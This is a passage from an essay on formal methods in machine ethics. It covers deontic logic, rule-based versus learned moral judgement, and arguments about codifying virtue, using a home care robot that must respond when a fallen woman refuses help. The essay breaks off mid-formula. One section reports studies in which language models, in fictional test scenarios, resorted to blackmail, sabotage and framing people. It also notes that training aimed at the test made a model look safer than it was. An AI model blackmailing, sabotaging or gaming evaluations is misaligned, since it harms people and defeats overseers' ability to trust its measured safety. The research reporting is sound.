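# Formal methods in machine ethics: what formal languages can and cannot do for moral evaluation and inclusive deliberation

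## What it means to formalise a moral judgement

Machine ethics tries to give machines a way to evaluate actions morally and to act on the result. It concerns the conduct of machines, whereas the older field of computer ethics concerns how people use them. In *Machine Ethics*, an early statement of the aim, Anderson and Anderson (2007) wanted machines to behave in an ethically acceptable way toward human users, and perhaps toward other machines. The field needs both philosophy and computer science, the disciplines of Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson respectively. It was still small in 2020, when Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for systems that had been built or described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers on 48 machines.

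Many machines behave well without moral premises in their programs. An airliner's autopilot, for example, protects its passengers because engineers made it reliable. The philosopher James Moor, whose scale Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss, called such machines implicit ethical agents. Machine ethicists mostly aim for what he called explicit ethical agents, whose programs contain moral premises and use them to select an action.

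Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide the task of a program that makes moral judgements into three stages. Their example is a program that must either censor or leave up a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Moral evaluation gathers the morally relevant features (a naked child, a historic document, a woman who is still alive) and rates each option by them. Moral assessment then sorts the options into categories such as permissible, impermissible and obligatory. Moral decision picks one of the permissible options and carries it out. Suppose censoring scores 3 points, leaving the post up scores 4, and any positive score counts as permissible. Both options are then permissible, and the program leaves the post up. A designer can formalise any one of these stages and leave the others to a person.

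### A formal language and its three parts

A norm is a statement of what someone must, may or must not do. To formalise it is to restate it in a formal language, a language with exact rules for which expressions it allows and what each one means. People who use such languages to state, test or automate moral evaluation are doing formal ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes the usual three components. A grammar fixes an alphabet and the ways of combining its symbols, and any string that the grammar does not generate is simply not an expression. By themselves these strings have no meaning, so a semantics lays down the conditions under which each one is true. Rules of inference then license steps from some expressions to others by their shape alone. (Strictly, the grammar gives the language and all three together make a logic, but nobody could state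 a norm with the grammar only.)

Take an ordinary norm from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006): you must return your friend's car by noon. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Let *r* stand for "you return the car" and *n* for "the car is back by noon". Write & for "and", ¬ for "not", and OB for "it is obligatory that". The norm becomes

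OB(*r* & *n*).

The grammar allows that string but not "*r* OB & *n*". Logicians define the formula's meaning using possible worlds, which here are all the ways the day could go. A world is acceptable if everybody meets every obligation in it. Something is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it holds in at least one, and impermissible if it holds in none. So the formula is true exactly when your friend has the car back by noon in every acceptable world.

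One standard inference rule lets us derive OB *p* from OB(*p* & *q*), whatever *p* and *q* may be. From OB(*r* & *n*), we can therefore derive OB *r*, meaning that you must return the car. Another rule lets us replace an expression inside OB with a logically equivalent one. Since "*r* & *n*" is equivalent to its own double negation, we can also derive OB¬¬(*r* & *n*). "Impermissible that *p*", or IM *p*, is defined as OB¬*p*, so this last formula is the same as IM¬(*r* & *n*), meaning that it is impermissible not to have the car back by noon. A computer can reach this conclusion, which is obvious to a person, by matching patterns without knowing what a car is.

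The restatement leaves out the rest of the encyclopedia's sentence about the car, which mentioned the least you can do (return it with as much battery charge as it had) and what lies beyond the call of duty (buying your friend dinner). The basic symbols cannot express either. The formalism also adds commitments that the English sentence did not have. Standard deontic logic assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, which implies that no two obligations can contradict each other. Anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas will object to that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the principle among those open to challenge.

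Formalisation removes ambiguity in how a sentence is structured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings. A writer using a formal language must choose between them by placing brackets. A woman's carer might be given an instruction of the same form, such as "call someone if she has fallen and she asks for help or she does not answer". On one reading, the carer calls whenever the woman does not answer, even if she is asleep in her armchair. On the other, the carer calls only if she has fallen. Most carers would guess the right reading, but a machine needs the brackets. The brackets don't make "fallen" any less vague, so someone still has to decide whether sliding slowly off a sofa counts.

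Exact norms can be written into a specification, which states exactly how a system must behave. Verification checks mathematically whether a model of the system meets its specification. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes the task for a moral machine as proving that its actions stay within the bounds of moral behaviour for its context. The article reports on a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Such a proof is worth having, but how much it shows about the real machine's moral behaviour depends on how closely the model resembles the machine and how well the specification captures morality.

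### Rules written in advance, judgements learned from data

Tolmeijer and colleagues trace the field's usual division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others, which separated top-down from bottom-up approaches and allowed for mixtures of the two. In a top-down approach, people write the rules first and the machine applies them. The familiar example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Fisher and colleagues point out that these laws offer no guidance to a machine that must choose between a grave harm to one person and a lesser harm to several. Moral rules are often vague and often conflict, and nobody at the seminar could point to a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. The main attraction of the top-down approach is that verification methods can be applied to explicit rules.

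In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of moral problems paired with the judgements it should reach. This does not require a finished moral theory, but someone has to supply the right judgements, and moral philosophers disagree about what those are. The trained system may also be unable to explain why its choice was the moral one. Training has since become the dominant method for AI in general, chiefly through human feedback on a system's answers. Baum and Slavkovik classify that work separately, as value alignment, because it aims at acceptable behaviour without explicit moral reasoning inside the machine.

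A mixed approach fixes some of the structure by hand and learns the rest. Anderson and Anderson describe one in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), where a doctor must decide whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons fixed three duties in advance: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm or letting it happen) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). They scored each option on each duty from −2, a strong violation, to +2, a strong affirmation. In one case, a patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent some fairly mild complications, and he understands what he is refusing. Accepting his decision scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for nonmaleficence and −1 for beneficence. Trying again scores −1, +1 and +1. A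 plain sum would favour trying again, by 1 to 0, but the medical ethicists say the doctor should accept the refusal.

So the weighing could not be simple addition, and the Andersons left it to a learning program. Their scheme allows 18 cases. They gave the program the ethicists' answers to four, and from those it derived a rule that also gave the right answer in the other 14. The rule is to challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The Andersons believe no one had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the experts' judgements. The result is neat, but it covers a very small domain. The researchers supplied the duties and the scale, and they took the answers from a published discussion of cases on which, they believed, bioethicists agreed, so we cannot tell from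 the experiment how well the method would work where experts disagree. They later used the rule in EthEl, an eldercare system that decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor.

The labels are imprecise. Fisher and colleagues list a later system by the same pair as an example of training, and they found it hard to say what a hybrid's advantages and drawbacks would be.

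### Two promises

People who formalise ethics hope, first, that it will sharpen human moral reasoning. A theory that sounds fine in a seminar may turn out to give no answer, or two different answers, when a programmer asks what it requires in a particular case. Anderson and Anderson quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2006 remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Harry Gensler's formal ethics, a 1990s system that applies symbolic logic to moral principles, rests on a similar hope but does not involve machines. The second hope is that machines will act within accepted norms and that their makers will be able to prove it. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, want AI agents that are "demonstrably aligned with human norms and values".

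Formal methods could make machines act more safely without improving human moral reasoning. Fisher and colleagues observe that rival moral theories can recommend exactly the same actions but give different reasons why those actions are right, and they leave open whether a machine needs those reasons. A machine may not need them to act safely, but understanding them is most of the point of improving human reasoning. A proof that a robot obeys its rules therefore contributes to safe conduct but does very little to help people reason better.

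The hope of formalising moral judgement is centuries old. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought natural languages too vague and ambiguous for exact reasoning and wanted to replace them with formal ones. He had already defined permission and prohibition in terms of obligation, much as in the example of the car. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham proposed judging actions by adding up the pleasures and pains they cause. The field is active today. The FEAR workshop's *Welcome to FEAR 2026* announced the third International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots for 3 November 2026 in Manchester. Scallan (2026) attended the tutorial the day before and, in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, quotes one of the chairs recalling that the first workshop drew about five people.

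### A robot, a fall and a refusal

The ALMI research project provides a harder example than the norm of returning a car. It built a prototype robot to support a person living at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the project worked with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona to define the robot's two tasks: helping the user cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support if there is a fire or if the robot detects the user lying on the floor.

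The robot is a TIAGo, a wheeled model from PAL Robotics that stands 110 to 140 centimetres tall. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists its equipment: a 3D camera on the head for detecting people and objects, a laser for navigating indoors, software that converts speech to text and text to speech, and one arm with a reach of 87 centimetres. It talks the user through the recipe step by step, fetches ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find things it cannot reach. It issues an alert if something unsafe happens that it cannot deal with. The arm can carry only 3 kilograms, so the robot cannot lift a person who has fallen and can do little more than talk to them and call someone.

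The project has reached trials with a real robot, a TIAGo. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, reports that in a home-like setting the robot moved between rooms, retrieved objects and adjusted its path to avoid a person. Before it set off, a form of verification called probabilistic model checking estimated how likely each plan was to succeed. These trials tested errands and routes, and the fall in the project's demonstration video was simulated.

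Calinescu and colleagues have written this norm as a rule that a computer can check: if the person has fallen, call for help, but if the person refuses help, respect the refusal. Each half seems right on its own, but the person refusing is on the floor, may be hurt or frightened, and already has some cognitive impairment. Under the rule that the Andersons' program learned for doctors, much would depend on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. A speech recogniser can register the word "no" but cannot detect how well the speaker understands the danger.

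People will also differ about what the robot ought to do. A daughter may think it should call even if her mother objects, while the mother thinks that a fall in her own kitchen is her own business. This is moral disagreement, in which people or moral theories give different answers to the same moral question. Moral uncertainty arises when a single decision-maker does not know which moral view is right. For example, a designer may lean toward the mother's view but think there is a fair chance that the daughter is right. Both differ from uncertainty about the facts. An X-ray would show whether the hip is broken, but it would not resolve the disagreement or the designer's moral uncertainty.

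Baum and Slavkovik expect disagreement and uncertainty to persist, since no moral theory has won enough agreement to serve as common ground. The two are easy to confuse because similar arithmetic can be applied to both. Scallan reports that Marcus Pivato of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne presented at the Manchester tutorial the idea of treating moral theories as voters and counting their ballots. The designer might use such a vote to decide what to do, but the mother and the daughter would have no say in it.

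Designers who want to give the robot this norm have several questions to settle, roughly in this order. They first decide whether to formalise the norm at all or leave the matter to human judgement. If they formalise it, they must decide whose moral views the rules will express, and then reduce the scene on the kitchen floor to things a machine can detect. They need a formal language that can express what is left, so that they can write the rules and check them against each other and against a model of the robot. Someone must then test whether readers without training in logic understand the result, because verification cannot show this. Whether the people who must live with the robot had a real chance to shape and contest its rules is also beyond what verification can show, and critics object that formal methods give the advantage to those skilled in the formalism. The larger question that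 follows is whether formal rules bring moral progress, meaning lasting improvement in moral beliefs or practices, and the final one is how much of either promise the evidence supports.

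## Deciding whether to formalise a norm at all

A designer who wants the care robot to respond well to a fall can put the norm into it in at least three ways. She can write a formal rule, such as "if the person has fallen and does not answer, call for help". She can collect descriptions of many falls, ask people what the robot should do in each, and train a program to predict their answers. Or she can write guidance in ordinary English, much as she would for a new carer, and train a language model on it. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. She can also do none of these and have the robot fetch a person.

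Rules have the most obvious advantages. People can read them before the robot acts, engineers can verify them against a model of the robot, and when a rule produces the wrong action, someone can find the line responsible. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Alejandro Rosas compares a rule-following healthcare robot to a cash machine. The robot follows instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and only the programmers use the ethical principles behind them. Rosas thinks this is enough for the care robots of the time, though probably not for one that has to make a patient feel loved. The approach depends on the programmers foreseeing which facts will matter, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can.

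### Can rules capture good judgement?

Uncodifiability is the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a morally competent person would judge right. McDowell (1979) gave it an influential defence in *Virtue and Reason*, using kindness as his example. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes an action will upset one person but another has a right to it, and the kind person must see that the right is what counts. Kindness therefore requires the sensitivity that makes someone fair and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex ability to recognise what situations require of us.

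Could someone write down what a person with this ability knows? McDowell's argument that they could not runs roughly as follows.

1. If this knowledge could take the form of rules, each right judgement would follow by deduction from a general principle and a description of the facts.
2. However carefully people draw up rules for their own moral outlook, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong.
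3. They need not have changed their minds when this happens. The rules may never have matched what they thought.
4. So the knowledge cannot take the form of rules.

McDowell's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that such cases will always turn up, but he offers less support for it than one might expect. He thinks it should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader, and he cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He puts more effort into countering one reason to doubt it, the assumption that because rational people are consistent, they must be following a principle that one could state.

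McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, sure that this is the same procedure. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with a later departure like this. So even in arithmetic, where there is a rule to state, correct answers cannot prove that an inner mechanism is applying it. If such a mechanism is not what makes the adding rational, then moral judgement can be rational without a statable rule.

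He also has an argument from hard cases, summarised in the course handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019). In a hard case we may run out of reasons and be left saying "You just don't see it." If moral judgements were deductions from principles, this would only show that we had not been clever enough to find the derivation, and the case would not really be hard.

Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. As Graff (2024) explains in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, particularists hold that moral reasoning does not require principles at all. They typically argue that the same consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a joke will amuse people is usually a reason to tell it, but not if what amuses them is somebody's humiliation. Particularism is a bigger problem for engineers than uncodifiability, because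 someone who accepts only uncodifiability can still use rules, as Martha Nussbaum does, provided that a person with good judgement decides when they apply.

### From people to machines

Joris Graff applies the argument to machines and asks whether one could be "functionally moral". Such a machine need not be conscious or bear responsibility, but it must reliably choose a morally acceptable option across a range of situations, including new ones. Graff assumes that people broadly agree on which options are acceptable, so the argument does not depend on moral disagreement.

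A machine that works from rules needs at least some of the form

F₁, …, Fₙ → A,

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. They have to be types, because a finite set of rules must apply to more than one situation. Graff's example is close to the case of the fall. A healthcare robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and he refuses. Should it alert his family? A programmer might write: if the patient refuses the medicine, and going without it raises the risk of a lethal disease, alert the family. But the right answer depends on whether he seems capable of a rational decision, and also on what his family is like. Are they overbearing, and if so, how badly? Graff follows Nussbaum in thinking that relationships have features that cannot recur even in principle, such as a particular shared history, and no type can cover a feature that occurs once.

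The programmer might instead use a more general condition, for instance that the family is "appropriately concerned" about the patient's health. The same problem then recurs, because the robot needs rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people express through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other things.

People miss morally relevant features too, and a machine with rigid rules may at least avoid some human biases. Graff replies that we can improve people by pointing out what they overlooked and appealing to their imagination, and we can see from their response whether they have understood. With a rule-based machine we can only add another rule, which fixes one kind of mistake without making the machine more sensitive in general. This is true, but how much it matters depends on how many rules we will have to add. If ten exceptions cover every case that will arise,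 the machine doesn't need to be more sensitive in general.

The argument is therefore strong against a complete code for moral life but much weaker against any particular norm. A finite rule always leaves something out, but the omission matters only if the missing feature occurs in practice and changes the right answer. For example, the woman's history with her daughter may be unique, but it has no bearing on whether to follow the rule "if the kitchen is on fire, call the fire brigade".

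Some unique facts can also enter a rule indirectly. A programmer cannot describe every way a family might be overbearing, but the robot can store the name of the person the woman wants it to call. She makes the judgement herself, and the rule uses only the result. This works less well if she has since fallen out with that person and nobody has updated the robot.

Graff concedes that machines may succeed in restricted areas, but only where someone can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter. Graff expects to find such areas mainly in what the philosopher Stuart Hampshire called public morality, where an agent acts for a public body, or perhaps for a company whose decisions affect the public interest. An official who took personal relationships into account would often act unfairly. Graff's best example is disaster triage, in which medical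 staff must divide scarce resources among too many patients. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it, partly because people think such decisions should not depend on one health worker's moral intuitions.

But public office is not sufficient. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made innocent administrative errors. The causes were complex, but several parliamentarians and journalists concluded that officials had relied too much on general checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases. Graff therefore adds that machines should not be used where we think officials ought to use discretion. This is only a rule of thumb, since we might accept self-driving cars with imperfect moral rules if they saved many lives, even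 though driving may call for personal judgement.

The care robot shows why the division between public and private is only a rough guide. A local authority might supply the robot, which would make its conduct a matter of public morality, but the refusal happens in a woman's own kitchen and concerns her and her family. A more useful test is how many exceptions the norm has and whether anyone can list them.

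### Can a machine take over a moral decision?

Even a complete set of rules would not satisfy Robert Sparrow (2021). *Why machines cannot be moral* gives the example of a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give, then follows the advice and sleeps well.

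Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong here. Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Neither Brian nor Charles is being foolish, because it doesn't matter who does the calculation or works out the repair. But a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later thinks he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for what he did, however good the advice was.

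Sparrow, drawing heavily on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, adds that the same moral advice can be profound or banal depending on who gives it. We take it seriously from people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake. In Sparrow's view, a machine has no such life, and no face or body expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from a show of it. It therefore can't give moral advice with authority or make a moral decision of its own. Sparrow concludes that the people who design and use the machine do all the ethics.

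Gogoshin (2023) changes the story in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. Hal, an AI, has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate, time is short, and he realises that nobody knew his father better than he did. Hal offers to help him work out what he should do in light of his own values and his father's. Adam accepts, knowing that he will have to live with the decision. Gogoshin thinks this Adam deserves no criticism, and she seems to be right, because he has taken the decision seriously and has not tried to pass on the responsibility.

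Gogoshin also replies that people go wrong mostly because they are weak-willed, selfish or inattentive, and less often because they do not know what is right, and that it is not clear machines would share these failings. Gogoshin adds that remorse may only be how humans come to behave well, and that a machine might detect and respond to what matters morally without feeling anything.

The case of Hal supports less than Gogoshin wants, though. Hal's advice is good because it matches Adam's values, and if Adam were a callous son, an accurate prediction would be callous too. Gogoshin grants that Hal need not have values of its own. The example does support using a machine to help someone apply their own values, which fairly describes a robot that follows instructions its user gave while calm and well.

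Sparrow warns against treating the robot as the one who decided. This is not an objection to writing rules. If designers and users make all the moral decisions anyway, a written rule is at least a decision that others can find and question. He also thinks there may be a strong reason not to use AI at all where the stakes are high and designers cannot anticipate the moral questions.

### Judgement learned from examples

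If the relevant features are too many to list, one might let a program find them. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, is a prominent attempt. A user types a short description of a situation and Delphi returns a verdict. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces some of its answers: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, killing a bear to please your child is bad, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. These answers are sensible, and Delphi produced them without anyone having to write rules for these cases.

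Jiang's team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from five earlier datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgements. In the datasets that include demographic information, these workers are overwhelmingly white and American.

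Talat and colleagues set out what such training can achieve at best. Let *s* be a description of a situation and *j* the judgement that a worker gave, and let *p*(*j* | *s*) be the probability that the model assigns to that judgement when it receives that description. Training adjusts the model to minimise a quantity such as

−Σ log *p*(*jₙ* | *sₙ*),

which adds up over all the examples and gets smaller as the model puts more probability on the answers people actually gave. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the spread of opinion one would find by polling those workers at that time.

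Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's moral judgements is a long way from ethics. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come very close, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Moral questions have no answer that can be checked this way, and majorities have believed terrible things. Hostility to Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe today, and a model trained on judgements from there could inherit it. Societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality because some people dissented and argued, and nobody can argue with a probability distribution. Jiang's team described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, but a system that answers "you shouldn't" is telling people what to do.

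Talat and colleagues call the method averaging, which is slightly imprecise because the model could in principle represent a 60 to 40 split. The minority view disappears only when the system outputs a single verdict. Their other criticisms are just as serious for a care robot. Delphi's training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds, so Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy. The descriptions were also short and gave hardly any context.

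A committee can write its bias into a rule, but a reader can find the bias there and object to it. The criticism of polls does not apply to every system that learns. The Andersons' medical program, for example, learned from cases on which they believed ethicists agreed. Every method faces the separate problem of how to combine conflicting views.

Graff has a different doubt about learned judgement, which goes back to Wittgenstein. Any set of training examples can be continued in many ways, and people mostly settle on the same one because they share a biology and an upbringing. A program does not share these, so a good record so far gives us limited grounds for trusting it in new cases. Graff imagines a robot that has learned to stop a forgetful patient from eating gluten. The robot may instead have learned to stop him from eating anything that looks like bread, and nobody would find out until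 gluten-free bread came on the market. The example is dated, since a current language model connected to a camera can read the label, but the worry still applies. Recent experiments have tested something close to it.

### Guidance in ordinary language

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, publishes a constitution that explains in ordinary prose how Claude should act and why. Guidance of this sort can mention tone of voice, family history or anything else that has a name, and it can give reasons, which a formal rule usually leaves out. A nurse or a daughter could read it without training in logic. But the effect of an instruction like "respect her wishes unless she is in serious danger" depends on how the model interprets it, and engineers have no exact specification to verify.

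*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how well models internalise such guidance. It reports tests of several kinds of training at Anthropic, mostly on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used fictional scenarios that tempt the model to do something plainly wrong in pursuit of a goal, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one set of experiments, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs before this training.

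Training the assistant on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios brought the rate down only to 15%, although every example showed it resisting the temptation. When the researchers used responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were equally good in both sets, so the explanations seem to have made the difference.

In another set of training examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and, for each one, had Claude write a difficult problem, draft a reply, and rewrite the reply to fit the section as closely as possible. Training on these examples worked as well as the best training on test-like scenarios and needed about one twenty-eighth of the data. The rewriting was essential, and without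 it the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

As McDowell and Graff would expect, right answers alone taught the model little that carried over to new cases. But adding the reasons helped a great deal, even in situations unlike the training examples, which fits less well with Graff's claim that a program cannot get the point of a moral example. Still, Anthropic was testing its own models in invented scenarios, and the wrongs were gross ones, such as blackmail, over which very few people would hesitate. Decent people do hesitate over harder cases, such as an old woman who says no.

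Training aimed directly at the test could also make a model look safer than it was, because it lowered the rate of misbehaviour there without improving the results of separate audits. Anthropic had used such training for a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that this model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

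For the robot, it matters most whether a language model can notice what is morally relevant without being told, but there is little evidence about this. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies of the moral competence of language models. Nearly all gave the model a description in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. By the survey's count, only one study required the model to extract those facts from a raw stream of information, and three tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more.

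The models often do well on what the studies test. Seven studies compared their moral judgements or reasoning with people's, and in several of them readers rated the models' work as good as people's or better, at least in some contexts. But whoever writes the prompt "an elderly woman has fallen, refuses help and seems confused" has already done most of the carer's job by noticing what matters. Snoswell and colleagues put the share of the work done in advance at 99%. None of the studies checked whether the reasons a model gave produced its verdict, so an articulate explanation to the woman's daughter might have little to do with why the robot stood by. The search for studies ended in July 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they may also be better at noticing what matters.

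### When people disagree

Each method needs someone to say what the right answer is, and sometimes nobody can say it for everyone. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, hold that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems, and their program GenEth helps ethicists work them out. In Poulsen and colleagues, they recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. The Inquirer's opinion piece *The promise of ethical machines* is stricter, saying that machines should function autonomously only where ethicists agree about what behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise, it warns, the public may turn against autonomous machines altogether.

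Some decisions cannot wait for moral agreement. In *Making Moral Machines*, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan give the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and must hit one person or another, with no time to consult anybody. They point out that people often have to choose despite moral disagreement, and that machines may have to as well. If self-driving cars would save thousands of lives a year, it would be odd to ban them because philosophers disagree about rare collisions.

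The care robot usually has more time than the car, but the Andersons' rule raises a different problem for it. The robot can involve a human only by contacting one, and contact may be exactly what the woman on the floor is refusing. Calling her daughter to ask what to do would already override her in part, and contacting nobody would side with her, so no option leaves the disputed question entirely to people. A remote carer who could talk to her through the robot, without sending anyone, would still intrude less than an ambulance.

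It also matters who has to agree. The woman and her daughter will live with the robot, and they may disagree with a consensus of ethicists.

In the same collection, Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which care robots have only "limited moral freedom". They may make moral decisions within situations that their designers have set out in advance, and safety takes priority. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back if the user is about to hit something. Putting safety first makes sense when a wheelchair might run someone over, but it does not settle how a robot should respond to a refusal. As Formosa and Ryan observe, a robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient always take his medicine, even when he had chosen not to. Such a robot would give no weight to respecting the woman's refusal.

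### Testing a candidate norm

These arguments suggest four things to check before formalising a norm. Do the people concerned agree on it? Can the robot detect the circumstances that trigger it? Are the exceptions few enough to list? How serious would a mistake be? The last answer determines how confident the designer needs to be about the others, and which way the robot should err when in doubt. The risk of a serious mistake is not in itself a reason to avoid rules, since a learned system's mistakes can be just as serious and are harder to foresee.

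The robot's instruction to call for help in a fire is clearly worth formalising. Everyone wants the robot to call, a smoke detector can trigger the call, burnt toast is the main exception, and a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire.

A norm that the robot should call when the woman is on the floor and does not answer is nearly as suitable for formalising. Hardly anyone would object to the call, and the robot can detect a person lying down and wait a set time for a reply. She might be asleep on the rug or stretching her back with her hearing aid out, but such exceptions are few and would result only in a needless phone call. A designer could reasonably formalise this norm and have the robot call when it is unsure.

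The norm for what the robot should do when the mother refuses a call for help after a fall is a poor candidate for formalisation. She and her daughter disagree about it, and the robot cannot tell whether she understands what she is refusing. She may have hit her head, she may fear hospitals because her husband died in one, she may have refused yesterday and been glad that someone came anyway, or she may have been lying there for an hour. Nobody would be confident that this list is complete. Either mistake can be serious, since an unwanted call invades her privacy and may lead her to switch the robot off for good, and respecting the wrong refusal could kill her.

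So Calinescu and colleagues' rule for this case, to respect the refusal, formalises the part of the norm least suited to formalisation. The designer can still write rules for the fire and the silent fall. For a refusal, she can formalise only the first step, connecting the woman by voice to someone the woman has chosen, who then decides whether to send help. That person can hear whether she sounds confused and may know about the husband. The woman would have to accept this arrangement before she fell, and her daughter may want a say too.

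## Deciding whose moral views the rules express

Suppose the designer has written the one rule for refusals that seemed safe. When the woman on the floor refuses help, the robot connects her by voice to the person she chose. One evening that person does not answer. The robot can call emergency support now, wait ten minutes and ask her again, or leave her alone. Her daughter would want it to call, her visiting nurse would want it to wait, keep her talking and ask again, and the woman wants it to go away. The designer cannot stay neutral by writing no rule for this case, because the robot would then leave her on the floor.

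A designer writing a robot's moral rules could adopt one moral theory and write the rules that follow from it, ask experts, ask the public, or combine several views by a formula. Pamela Robinson poses the same problem on a larger scale in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2024). She imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways, and asks how to proceed when people disagree about what morals it should have. Some of that disagreement might disappear if everyone had more time and information, but a robot that goes on sale next year will have to act while people still disagree.

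### One theory for every case

Della Foresta (2020) argues for basing a machine's ethics on a single theory. He thinks consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, is the most plausible choice, and he uses a scenario with autonomous vehicles to show how it would guide them. Using one theory makes the programmer's job clearer and keeps the robot consistent from case to case. But it will not satisfy people who reject the theory, and few designers are certain enough of any theory to be comfortable imposing it on other people.

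A designer who is unsure could still follow the theory she finds most likely. Suppose she is considering three views of the refused call. On the welfare view, the robot should do whatever is best for the woman's health and comfort. On the autonomy view, it should respect her decision. On the relationship view, it should protect the trust between her and those who look after her. The designer's credences, the probabilities she gives to each view being right, are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively. The robot makes the call because she finds the welfare view most likely.

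MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this procedure depends on how one counts theories. The designer may notice that her welfare view is really two views she finds equally likely, one that counts only physical health and one that also counts distress. Each now has a credence of 0.275. Calling is still right on both, but the autonomy view is now her favourite at 0.30, so the robot should leave the woman alone, even though only the designer's labels for her own opinions have changed. She can avoid this problem by asking which option, rather than which theory, is most likely to be right. That option is again calling, at 0.55.

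A worse problem remains after that repair: neither procedure accounts for how much is at stake. A different designer might be 51% sure that calling is slightly better than waiting, and 49% sure that calling would gravely wrong a competent adult. Calling just because the first view is slightly more likely seems reckless. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, people hedge against ordinary risks by accepting a slightly higher chance of a small mistake to avoid a large one, and it is hard to see why moral risks should be different.

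### Averaging over moral views

The method that MacAskill and colleagues recommend by default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports an action. Scallan, who heard Marcus Pivato explain the concept in Manchester in November 2026, describes it as the moral analogue of utility. If a view can express it as a number, the expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

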